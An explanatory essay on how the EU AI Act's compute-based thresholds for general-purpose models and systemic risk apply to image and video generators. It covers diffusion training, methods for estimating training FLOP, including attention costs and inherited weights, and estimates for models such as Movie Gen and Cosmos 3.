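# Image and Video Generation Models under the EU's Compute-Based Presumption of Systemic Risk

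## Image and video generators and the EU's two compute thresholds

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces its chapter on general-purpose AI models, which are models of significant generality that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Developers have extra duties for the general-purpose models that lawmakers associated with "systemic risk", and the main test for that risk is the amount of computation used in training. Under Article 51(2), in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. This threshold applies regardless of what the model produces, so a video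 generator can exceed it just as a language model can.

If a company trains a text-to-video model, which turns a written description into a clip, with 2 × 10^25 operations, EU law presumes that the model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The company must then comply as the provider of a model with systemic risk unless it persuades the European Commission otherwise. It is less clear whether this presumption is sensible. The same 10^25 threshold applies to language models, although the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) note that models generating images or video typically have a narrower range of capabilities, since language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason.

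### How a company trains a video generator

Many current image and video generators are diffusion transformers, which are trained on compressed data because a raw clip is too large to model pixel by pixel. Five seconds of video at 1280 × 720 pixels and 24 frames a second contain about 110 million pixels. Developers therefore train a separate network, an autoencoder, to turn the clip into a much smaller block of numbers and to turn that block back into something close to the original. If the autoencoder shrinks height and width eightfold and time fourfold (plausible settings, chosen here for illustration), the block has 160 × 90 × 30 positions. The main model reads the block in small patches, say two positions by two, and processes each patch as one latent token, as a language model processes a word piece. The five-second clip becomes 108,000 latent tokens, and a single image of the same resolution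 becomes 3,600.

The main model is a transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies language models, and it learns from damaged copies of these tokens. For each training clip the software draws random noise ε and a noise level t between 0 and 1, then mixes the noise into the clean compressed clip x₀. In one common version the mixture is

x_t = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · ε

so that at t = 0.1 most of the clip survives and at t = 0.9 hardly any of it does. The network f receives the mixture, the noise level and a numerical encoding c of the clip's caption, and outputs an estimate of the noise. The software computes the squared error, ‖ε − f(x_t, t, c)‖², adjusts the network's parameters slightly to reduce it, and moves on to the next clip. A caption such as "a dog runs along a beach" makes it easier to work out what lies under the noise, and this is how the network comes to associate words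 with shapes and movements. To make a new clip, the software starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little noise at each step, with the user's prompt in place of the caption. The autoencoder then converts the cleaned tokens back into pixels.

A natively multimodal model both handles language and generates images or video. Its developer trains it on text as well as on pictures or clips, and all of that training counts toward a single compute total. Two models may each have a total of 2 × 10^25 operations, even though one developer used nearly all of them to train its model to remove noise from video, while the other used nine tenths on text and computer code and the rest on pictures. The second model can answer questions and write programs as well as generate pictures. If the Commission is right about language, most of what makes the second model a candidate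 for "high-impact capabilities" has little to do with its pictures, and a threshold based only on total compute cannot distinguish it from the first.

Google's line-up in late 2026 includes Veo for video, Nano Banana for images, Gemini Omni, and Genie, a world model (a model that predicts how a scene will change, in this case as a user explores it), according to Google DeepMind's *Veo 3.1* page. Google made Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash generally available on 5 November, according to Mediasat's *Google launches Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, cuts video generation price by 30%* (2026). Users can refine its 15-second clips in conversation, as one would expect of a natively multimodal model, although a language model passing instructions to a separate generator could look much the same from outside. In July, the Chinese company ByteDance launched Seedance 2.5, which makes 30-second clips with sound, according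 to ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026). Runway makes video generators and sells access to other companies' generators; its *Product Updates & Changelog* (2026) shows that it added new image models from Kling, MiniMax and Ideogram in November. Creative Bloq's *So, what are the best AI video generators* includes Adobe's Firefly and Luma AI's Ray among the leading video tools.

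### Why regulators count arithmetic

The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a floating-point operation (FLOP) as any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers, the format in which computers usually handle fractions and very large values. Training a neural network consists almost entirely of such operations, mostly multiplications and additions. In a worked example, the Commission uses a peak of 989 trillion operations a second for Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, and assumes that training uses about half of that capacity. At that lower rate, 10,000 chips would need roughly 47 days to perform 2 × 10^25 operations.

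The amount of computation is a practical measure for regulators because it reflects both the size of the model and the amount of data, and the European Commission considers it reasonably straightforward for providers to estimate. Companies also reserve computing capacity well before a large training run, so they can know that a model will pass a threshold before it has any capabilities to test. Using benchmarks that early would require forecasting the results.

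Training compute measures a model's danger, and even its ability, only indirectly. The Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities and keeps open the possibility of other criteria. Lawmakers had set a fairly demanding standard. They wrote in a recital of the Act (an explanatory passage before the articles), reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, that thresholds "should be strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk. For a video generator, those are three separate predictions. More compute might well produce sharper and more coherent clips without making the model more general, and it might make the model more general without adding to the risks the Act addresses. Compute is easier to defend as a first filter for choosing which providers' models to examine more closely than as a final judgment. The Act partly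 works this way, since a provider may contest the classification, but the extra duties begin before that closer examination has ended.

According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the 10^25 threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which at that time came from "a handful of companies". In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that observers expected tens of models to exceed it within months. It also reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but that the Commission had not committed to one. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which includes that summer's amendments to the Act, still has 10^25. As more models exceed a fixed threshold,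 exceeding it becomes weaker evidence that a model is among the most advanced, which weakens the presumption for both language models and video generators.

### The two levels and their duties

The lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, comes from the European Commission's guidelines, not the Act. Under the Commission's indicative test, a model is general-purpose if its training compute exceeds that figure and it can generate language, images from text or video from text. The Commission based the figure on the compute developers typically use to train a model with about one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) on a large amount of data. Its comparison covered seven language models and one image diffusion model, which used about 10^23 FLOP. A model above the threshold may not be general-purpose, for instance if it can only sharpen pictures, and a model below the threshold may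 be. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said that it will base its enforcement on them.

A company whose model is general-purpose has four main duties, which the European Commission's *Article 53* page sets out:

- keep technical documentation on the model, its training and its evaluation, and hand it on request to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) or to national authorities;
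- give the businesses that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect the reservations of rights holders who object to the use of their work;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the Union. The European Commission exempts models under a free and open-source licence from the documentation duties and the need for a representative if the developer publishes the parameters and does not charge for the model. The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory. These duties start at the lower threshold and cover much of what artists and film studios want to know about a generator. The video model in the example, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, uses 200 times as much compute as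 that threshold.

At 10^25 FLOP, the Act's own presumption of systemic risk takes effect. The company must notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, once the model has reached the threshold or the company knows that it will. Because companies plan their computing in advance, the Commission wants them to estimate the total before the main training run starts. The maker of the example model would therefore probably have to notify the Commission before the model had produced any clips. It could argue in the notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but its obligations would still apply while the Commission considered the argument.

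Those obligations come on top of the ones at the lower threshold. *Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level, track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, and protect the model and the hardware that holds it against attack. The open-source exemption no longer applies, which could matter to a developer that wants to release a large video model as open source. The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold as having systemic risk if it finds the model's capabilities or impact equivalent.

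The type of output therefore matters only at the lower threshold, which lists language, text-to-image and text-to-video generation. Once a model counts as general-purpose, the presumption in Article 51(2) depends only on compute.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that providers that placed a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The company in the example would have no grace period if it released its model today. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that the duties for general-purpose models and the power to fine are both in effect.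 Many businesses came to think the whole law was delayed after the amendments of July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate part of the Act.

The AI Office began enforcement quickly, with requests for information rather than fines. It sent its first formal requests in late August 2026. One set, described in Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, concerned safety, security and outside evaluation. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content. Verification is weaker. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complain that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers themselves declare. They ask the EU to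 build the capacity to check such claims, including claims about compute. For now, the main evidence of whether a video model near the 10^25 threshold is above or below it comes from the company itself.

### Systemic risk and catastrophic risk

Much of the disagreement about whether a video generator belongs above the upper threshold comes from two different ideas of danger, catastrophic risk and systemic risk. Catastrophic risk here means a risk of mass casualties or comparable large-scale damage that is hard to reverse, such as an engineered epidemic. The Act's "systemic risk" is wider and doesn't require a threat to life. Article 3(65) defines it as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the Union market and can spread at scale. That impact may come from the model's reach alone, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public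 health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

In its questions and answers on the Act, the European Commission gives examples of systemic risk that include easier development of chemical or biological weapons, loss of control over autonomous models, harmful discrimination and disinformation at scale. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* reports that the Commission's list when enforcement started in August 2026 included incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, cyber-attacks, people losing control of a model, manipulation and harm to fundamental rights. A model that only makes video seems unlikely to contribute much to the first three risks on that list, but deepfakes, which are convincing false footage of real people, bear on both manipulation and fundamental rights. The presumption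 will therefore seem absurd for a video generator to someone who reads "systemic" as "catastrophic", though it may not under the definition as written.

But the definition also requires the risk to be *specific* to high-impact capabilities, meaning those at the level of the most advanced models. If a small, cheap generator can produce the same deepfakes as the 2 × 10^25 FLOP model, the harm may be serious and widespread and still fall outside the definition, because it does not depend on being at the frontier. The case for the upper threshold therefore depends on what the largest generators can do that smaller ones cannot, which requires evidence about how these models change with compute.

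Other parts of the Act cover deepfakes without any compute threshold. According to Legal 500, those who use AI to make deepfakes have had to disclose them since 2 August 2026. Generated content has had to carry machine-readable marks since the same date, with a transition until 2 December 2026 for output from systems already on the market. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview explains that, from December 2026, the Act also prohibits AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material. For a video generator already subject to these rules and to the copyright duties that apply from the lower threshold, classification above 10^25 mainly adds early notification, testing for systemic risks, incident reporting and security for the model.

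## How much compute these models use and how it is counted

The annex to the European Commission's guidelines describes two ways to estimate a model's training compute, one based on the chips and one on the model's architecture, but a company may use any method. The company must document its assumptions, and the estimate must, in its best judgement, be accurate to within 30%. When it notifies the Commission, it gives the total to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Because of the 30% margin, a company could in good faith report 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25, which is above it.

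### Counting from the chips

The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the training time in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, and U is the average share of that peak speed that the run achieves. The annex applies the formula to the image diffusion model that helped to set the lower threshold, which has one billion parameters and took 200,000 hours on Nvidia's A100 chips. The Commission assumes a peak of 300 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation, which gives

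200,000 × 3,600 × (3 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP

or about 10^23. The upper threshold requires about a hundred times as much. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100 hours, or 10,000 chips for 29 days. The same 10,000 chips could repeat the annex's image run in under eight hours.

Utilisation is often the least certain of the four quantities. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%. Performing 10^25 FLOP takes 14 million H100 hours at 20% utilisation and 4.7 million at 60%. A company that knows its chip hours exactly but guesses its utilisation can therefore easily produce an estimate outside the 30% margin.

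Peak speed also depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. Chips typically perform about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so a company that trains with 8-bit numbers has to use the higher peak speed in the formula. Training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and calculates them again later. The company may leave this repeated work out of its count, but a measure of how busy the chips were will include it unless the company subtracts it.

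Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation because it is simple, works for any kind of model and reveals little about a company's training techniques. Its main weakness is that it can't separate two jobs running on the same chip, which is awkward when the rules count only one of them.

### Counting from the model

The second method estimates the number of operations directly. For large language models, the annex offers a well-known approximation:

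C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training takes about 6 × P × D operations, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. As the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters, takes about four more operations per parameter, bringing the total to about six per parameter per token. A model with 30 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would need about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

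The two methods usually give similar estimates for models whose developers publish enough detail to compare them. Erben and colleagues used 23 pairs of estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the compute behind AI models, and found that the two differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They recommend that companies report both figures and use the geometric mean (the square root of their product), and that regulators look more closely when the figures are far apart.

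For video, 6PD can be much too low because it leaves out most of the compute used by attention, the step in which a transformer compares each token with the others. If a clip has n tokens and the model has width d (it represents each token as a list of d numbers), comparing one token with all the others takes about 2nd operations in each layer, and combining the results takes another 2nd. The backward pass again takes twice as many operations as the forward pass, so attention adds about 12nd operations per token per layer during training. Because this number is itself proportional to n, doubling the length of a clip doubles the number of tokens but quadruples the total operations added by attention.

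Meta's video model shows how large the gap can be. According to *Movie Gen* (2024), it has 30 billion parameters, 48 layers and a width of 6,144. In the high-resolution stage of training, a full-length clip has 256 frames of 768 × 768 pixels. The autoencoder shrinks height, width and time eightfold, and the model reads the result in patches of two positions by two, which leaves 48 × 48 × 32 = 73,728 tokens. The two costs per token are then:

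- parameters: 6 × 30 billion ≈ 1.8 × 10^11 operations;
- attention: 12 × 73,728 × 6,144 × 48 ≈ 2.6 × 10^11 operations.

Attention takes up 59% of the total compute, which is about 2.4 times what 6PD predicts. For a clip of the same length at 256 × 256 pixels, which has 8,192 tokens, attention takes up only 14%. For a single image of that size, it takes up about half a percent. The approximation is therefore adequate for small images but gets worse as clips become longer and higher in resolution. If the same model processed the five-second, 108,000-token clip from the earlier example, attention would take up 68% of the compute.

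Language models rarely have this problem because developers do most of their training on shorter sequences. Erben and colleagues checked the simple formula on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained mostly on sequences of about 8,000 tokens. The simple formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. They suggest using more detailed formulas if training comes to rely mainly on sequences of more than 100,000 tokens, though Movie Gen needed one at 73,728 tokens.

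The annex warns about long sequences, but the warning seems to contain a mistake. In a footnote, the European Commission treats 6PD as safe for any model whose *parameter count* is well above its context length in tokens divided by twelve. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020), which the Commission cites for the formula, states the corresponding condition for the model's *width*. The width version follows from the arithmetic. A standard transformer layer of width d has about 12d² parameters, which require 24d² operations per token in the forward pass. For a context of n tokens, attention in a language model requires about 2nd operations per token, because each token is compared only with earlier ones. Attention therefore adds little compute when d is much larger than n/12.

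Movie Gen falls exactly on that line, since one twelfth of 73,728 is 6,144. Its attention also uses about twice as much compute as a language model's, because every token is compared with later tokens as well as earlier ones. 6PD is therefore unsuitable under Kaplan and colleagues' condition. Movie Gen easily passes the footnote's condition, however, as 30 billion is nearly five million times 6,144. Even a model with only one billion parameters would pass until its context approached 12 billion tokens, which is more than six days of continuous footage at the compression in the earlier example. The footnote's condition is thus too lenient to identify video models for which 6PD is unsuitable.

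A company can still count its compute correctly despite the mistake, because the European Commission recommends 6PD only for "some dense large language models". Its general formula multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass, including those for attention. But a video company that uses 6PD after checking that its model meets the footnote's condition could report less than half of the compute it used.

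### What goes into the total

The two thresholds use different definitions of training compute. For the 10^23 threshold, a company counts only the computation that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, it counts cumulative compute, which the Act's recitals describe as computation across the activities meant to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment, including pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission turns this into a general rule that companies should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities, and lists some inclusions and exclusions.

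Captions show how the rule on synthetic data works, because a video generator needs millions of them and people have written very few. *Movie Gen* reports that Meta captioned 70% of its clips with the 8-billion-parameter version of a Llama 3 video model and the rest with the 70-billion-parameter version. If such captions are not publicly accessible, the company must count the compute used to generate them, including any captions it discarded. If captioning a clip means processing 2,000 tokens, most of them from its frames, captioning 100 million clips would take about 10^22 FLOP, less than 1% of the estimate for Movie Gen below. The annex counts the captioning but doesn't mention training the captioner, which took much more compute.

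Developers need not count the compute used to generate synthetic data if the data is public. NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes a family of models that process and generate language, images, video, sound and robot actions. NVIDIA trained them partly on synthetic scenes of robots, traffic, warehouses and people, and released those datasets. If NVIDIA had kept the scenes private, the compute used to generate them would have counted, although they would have improved the models just as much. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute for synthetic data more broadly, because other developers can reuse the data and generating it doesn't itself update the model, but they acknowledge that the recital supports counting that compute.

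It is less clear whether the compute used to filter training data counts. *Cosmos 3* describes using a 31-billion-parameter model to judge the quality of some training examples. Although this creates no new training data, the general rule probably covers it, since better examples make a better model. Companies may exclude compute used to evaluate the finished model, but filtering evaluates the training data instead.

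Companies may also leave out compute used for red-teaming and for exploratory research from which their staff only learn how to train more efficiently. Compute used to train auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores outputs during training, is also excluded, as is compute used to train the parent model in distillation, where a developer trains one model to imitate another. The distillation exclusion could matter a great deal for video, because developers distill large generators into faster models that need far fewer denoising steps. A student model's total might be 10^23 FLOP even if training its parent took 2 × 10^25.

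That works only if the student starts from scratch. In practice, a developer may well start it from a copy of the parent's weights, and the European Commission says that the compute used to produce pre-existing weights counts when a company integrates them into a new model, for instance as a starting point. The annex does not explain which rule takes priority when a parent supplies both the weights and the examples to imitate. The guidelines also treat later development by the same provider as part of the original model's lifecycle, so a company would struggle to argue that the parent's compute doesn't count toward its own fast version built on the parent's weights.

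The rule on existing weights also covers averaging. Meta made its final video model by averaging the parameters of several fine-tuned versions, and the compute used to fine-tune all of them counts. The pre-training they shared should presumably count only once, as Erben and colleagues recommend.

### Compute inherited from a language model

Most generators need a text encoder, a network that turns the prompt into numbers. Developers often use an existing language model as the encoder and freeze it, so that its parameters stay the same while the generator learns. *Movie Gen* lists three pre-trained encoders, including UL2, which Google trained on a large amount of text. It is uncertain whether the compute used to train such an encoder counts toward the generator's total.

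The wording of the annex favours counting the compute used to train a frozen encoder. The encoder consists of pre-existing weights that the company has built into the generator, and its ability to interpret language contributes to what the generator can do. The generator also needs the encoder for every prompt, whereas the developer can discard a reward model after training.

The argument against counting a frozen encoder's compute is that the encoder may be a separate model whose output the generator receives, like the output of a program that resizes pictures. The annex's examples of integration are merging weights, averaging them and using them as a starting point, all of which absorb the old weights into new ones. Counting the encoder's compute can also give odd results. If a developer attached a small image generator to a frozen Llama 3.1 405B, the generator's total would include 3.8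 × 10^25 FLOP from Llama and exceed the upper threshold before any training on images. But if frozen weights were excluded altogether, a company could freeze the language part of a combined model and report only the compute for the rest.

Erben and colleagues take a middle position. If a developer trains separate models for different types of data and then fuses them, they would add up the compute used for each. If a developer builds a model from several existing ones, they would count only the largest total, so ten models of 10^25 FLOP each would still count as 10^25 FLOP. Under the annex, the total would apparently be 10^26 FLOP. The researchers concede that their rule could let a company hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones.

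It is much clearer how to count compute when a company adds image generation to its own language model through further training. Suppose Meta had trained Llama 3.1 405B for another 10^23 FLOP on pictures. The resulting model's total would be about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so it would be presumed to have high-impact capabilities, even though pictures accounted for less than 0.3% of its training compute. If Meta had instead spent the 10^23 FLOP on a separate image generator and let the language model write its prompts, the generator's total would have stayed near 10^23. Users might hardly notice the difference, but the model producing the images would have about 380 times as much training compute in the first design.

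Cosmos 3 is a real example of inheritance, and its compute is close enough to the threshold that whether it crosses depends on the counting rules. Its largest version, Cosmos3-Super, has two halves with about 32 billion parameters each. One handles language and visual understanding, and the other generates images, video, sound and actions. According to *Cosmos 3*, NVIDIA started from Qwen3-VL-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that reads text and images, trained it further, and copied the resulting weights into the generating half. It then trained the generating half on 17.86 trillion tokens, followed by another 1.9 trillion, and kept the language half frozen during at least the first of these stages.

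The 6PD formula gives 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for training the generating half. Attention raises this considerably because NVIDIA packed the training data into windows of 74,000 tokens. The total would be 1.3 × 10^25 if each window had been filled by a single clip, but it must have been lower because many windows were shared by images and short clips. A clip at the lowest resolution takes up only about 6,000 tokens even at its maximum length. NVIDIA's mix of resolutions in pre-training gives a total of about 7.6 × 10^24, assuming that the mix describes shares of tokens and stayed the same throughout, and that every clip was as long as its resolution allowed.

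The compute used to train Qwen3-VL-32B must be added to that. The annex gives starting from existing weights as an example of integration, so this compute should count even if that of frozen encoders does not. Assuming Alibaba trained the language model on 36 trillion tokens, the amount used for two of the small language models in the annex, 6PD gives another 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP. NVIDIA's further training of the language half adds at most about 1.5 × 10^23. The total for Cosmos3-Super is then between 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.0 × 10^25, depending on attention. With the middle estimate for attention, the total would exceed the threshold if Alibaba used more than about 13 trillion tokens.

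Cosmos3-Super has therefore probably passed 10^25 FLOP under the annex's counting method, though its visual training alone probably did not use that much. This doesn't settle NVIDIA's legal position, because the guidelines have separate provisions for a company that modifies someone else's model.

### Estimates for particular models

Movie Gen is now two years old but remains useful because Meta published how many examples the model saw at each stage. It trained on 1.94 billion images, then 394.8 million low-resolution clips, then 73.8 million high-resolution clips. If every clip had the maximum number of frames, the three stages used about 0.09 × 10^24, 0.68 × 10^24 and 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, including attention. The last stage used less than a fifth as many clips as the one before it but more than three times the compute. The total of 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP is an upper limit for these stages because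 many clips were shorter. If all the clips had been in the shortest group, the total would be 1.2 × 10^24. Neither total includes fine-tuning, the text encoders or the separate 7-billion-parameter model that enlarges finished clips, but Movie Gen's video model was almost certainly below 10^25 FLOP unless the compute for a very large encoder is counted.

*Seaweed-7B* (2025) reports that a seven-billion-parameter video model trained with moderate compute matched or outperformed larger models trained with far more. A model of that size is very unlikely to reach the upper threshold. By the 6PD formula, it would have to train on about 240 trillion tokens to do so. Even if attention tripled the compute per token, it would need 80 trillion, four times as many as Cosmos3-Super processed.

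Reports of the hardware used for NVIDIA's first Cosmos models do not show that any one of them exceeded 10^25 FLOP. Reports say NVIDIA used 10,000 H100s for three months, which comes to 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP assuming 40% utilisation throughout. But the threshold applies to each model, and *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes a family, including several autoregressive models, which produce a video piece by piece, and a separate diffusion decoder. If NVIDIA divided that compute evenly among four or more models, each would be below the threshold. Some of the chip time may also have gone to experiments that don't count towards it.

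| Model | Inputs | Main assumptions | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image diffusion model in the annex | 200,000 A100 hours | 50% of peak speed | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| *Movie Gen*, video model | 30 billion parameters; images and clips seen at each stage | All clips at the shortest or the longest length; attention included | 1.2–3.2 × 10^24 |
| *Seaweed-7B* | 7 billion parameters | 6PD | No total; 10^25 would take about 240 trillion tokens |
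| First Cosmos family | 10,000 H100s for three months, as reported | 40% of peak speed throughout | 3.1 × 10^25 for the whole family |
| *Cosmos 3*, Super version, visual training only | 32 billion parameters; 19.8 trillion tokens | No attention cost, or one clip filling every window | 0.38–1.3 × 10^25 |
| *Cosmos 3*, Super version, with inherited weights | As above, plus Qwen3-VL-32B | 36 trillion tokens for the inherited model | 1.1–2.0 × 10^25 |

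No standalone image or video generator is publicly known to have exceeded 10^25 FLOP, though some may well have. Erben and colleagues report that training compute for notable AI models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. If compute for the largest video generators had grown at that rate since Movie Gen, they would have passed the threshold by now, even starting from the lower estimate. But video companies may have increased their compute more slowly, and Seaweed-7B suggests that they can improve a generator without using much more of it.

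Better evidence would have to come from the leading developers, but no training total appears to be public for Google's Veo, ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, Kling or Runway's own generators. Erben and colleagues note that developers seldom report training compute, and often don't explain how they estimated it when they do. Using Epoch AI's data, they projected how many AI models of all kinds would exceed 10^25 at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Their projections ranged from 25 to 2,007, and they recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 partly because the Commission might not have enough staff to assess so many models.

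## When an image or video generator counts as a general-purpose model

Article 51 covers only general-purpose AI models, so a video generator that isn't one stays outside the presumption even at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can't designate it as having systemic risk either. Its developer also avoids the duties that start at the lower threshold, including the copyright policy and the training summary. Companies have to judge for themselves whether a model is general-purpose. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that these requests, in August 2026, showed that the Office expects companies to have checked the criteria already.

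### The definition and the recitals

Article 3(63), as it appears on the European Commission's page, defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality", is capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications. The article exempts models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. It mentions self-supervision, in which a model learns from raw data without human labels, as a typical feature, not a requirement. It doesn't specify any type of output or explain how to determine whether two tasks are distinct.

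Two recitals clarify some of this. Recital 98 would treat any model with at least a billion parameters, trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data, as general enough. Read literally, that could include a billion-parameter network that only sharpens photographs, but the Commission does not read it that way. Recital 99 calls large generative models a typical example of general-purpose models because they can flexibly generate video, images, audio and text, and such content can "readily accommodate" many different tasks.

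Recital 99 is the best textual support for including image and video generators, since lawmakers named both outputs. But they may have been thinking of one model with several outputs, and "readily accommodate" is a weaker standard than "competently performing". If a picture of a bridge is used in an engineer's presentation, a children's book and an advertisement, the generator has accommodated three purposes by performing one task. Recitals guide the reading of an EU law but cannot replace its articles, so the article's stricter phrase should prevail where the two differ.

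### The Commission's criterion and its reasons

The guidelines turn this definition into a test with two parts, training compute of 10^23 FLOP and the ability to generate language, images from text or video from text. The European Commission counts code as text and speech as audio, so a model that generates only code or only speech can also meet the test.

The European Commission gives different reasons for counting language models and image or video models as general-purpose. It writes that "no other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities" as language. It says image and video models are typically narrower but "may nevertheless be considered to be general-purpose AI models" because they can generate a wide range of visual outputs, and this flexibility can accommodate a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission sets the same compute figure for both kinds of model.

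According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the criterion is "not an absolute rule", and it allows exceptions in both directions.

In April 2025, the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines* (2025) initially proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP for any model that could generate text or images, and did not mention video. The Commission later raised the threshold tenfold because several of the smaller models used to set it came from academic groups and non-profits that had trained them purely for research. It considered these models unrepresentative of those the Act should cover.

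The legal form also changed. Under the draft's rebuttable presumption, a model above the threshold was general-purpose and a model below it was not, unless there was evidence to the contrary. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, notes that the final text replaces the word "presumption" with "indicative criterion". The final criterion therefore indicates what the Commission expects to find, but does not formally place the burden of proof on the company. Under the 10^25 rule, by contrast, the presumption is in the Act itself and the provider carries that burden.

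For visual models, the most important change was replacing "images" with "text-to-image" and "text-to-video". The draft had hinted at this distinction by specifying that its example of an upscaler, a model that increases the resolution of pictures, could not generate images from a text description. Another draft example treated coding as a narrow set of tasks, which might have kept a code-only model from counting as general-purpose. The final version, published three months later, omits that example, so the Commission evidently had not settled what counts as narrow.

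The guidelines do not appear to have changed in 2026. The European Commission's page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) lists only the version of 18 July 2025. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* gives the publication date as 18 July 2026, exactly a year later, which is probably a mistake. It lists no change to the definition of a general-purpose model among those it attributes to the Digital Omnibus. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has also published answers to frequently asked questions about how it interprets the definition, and that companies still find the distinctions hard to apply. The Commission has promised to review the guidelines when practical experience or technology makes this necessary, and may amend or withdraw them.

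### Whether many pictures amount to many tasks

The Commission's case for including visual models comes down to two premises:

1. A model that can generate a wide range of visual outputs can perform a wide range of distinct tasks.
2. A model that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks displays significant generality.

One could reject the first premise by arguing that drawing a cat and drawing a bridge are the same task with different subjects, because the model turns a description into a picture by the same denoising procedure each time. Similarly, a calculator can do an unlimited number of sums, but nobody would call it general-purpose for that reason.

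The objection that an image generator performs only one task is stronger if tasks are distinguished by the skill they need rather than by the procedure the model follows. A language model also follows one procedure, predicting the next token, whether it is answering a legal question or writing a program, so counting by procedure would make it a single-task model too. Law and programming need different skills, and a good lawyer may be unable to program. But an illustrator who can draw a cat can usually draw a bridge, so by this standard generating a thousand subjects in the same style adds little to the number of tasks a model can perform.

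A defender of the Commission would reply that people do much more with these models than change the subject of an image or video. They retouch photographs, lay out posters, design products, plan film scenes and simulate traffic for driving software. Different professions used to do this work, and skill at one task doesn't guarantee skill at another. The defender can also point to the many products that companies build on these models. That point is weaker, because Article 3(63) lists integration into downstream systems as a separate condition, and a model could do the same job in a hundred products.

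The European Commission gives examples of models that fall outside the definition of a general-purpose model. One is a language model trained with only 10^22 FLOP. The others are each trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold, but are still excluded if they can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks.

| A model trained specifically for | Does the criterion point to a general-purpose model? |
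|---|---|
| Transcribing speech | Yes, because it generates text |
| Generating speech from text | Yes, because it generates speech |
| Increasing the resolution of images | Yes, because it generates images |
| Filling in damaged or missing parts of images | Yes, because it generates images |
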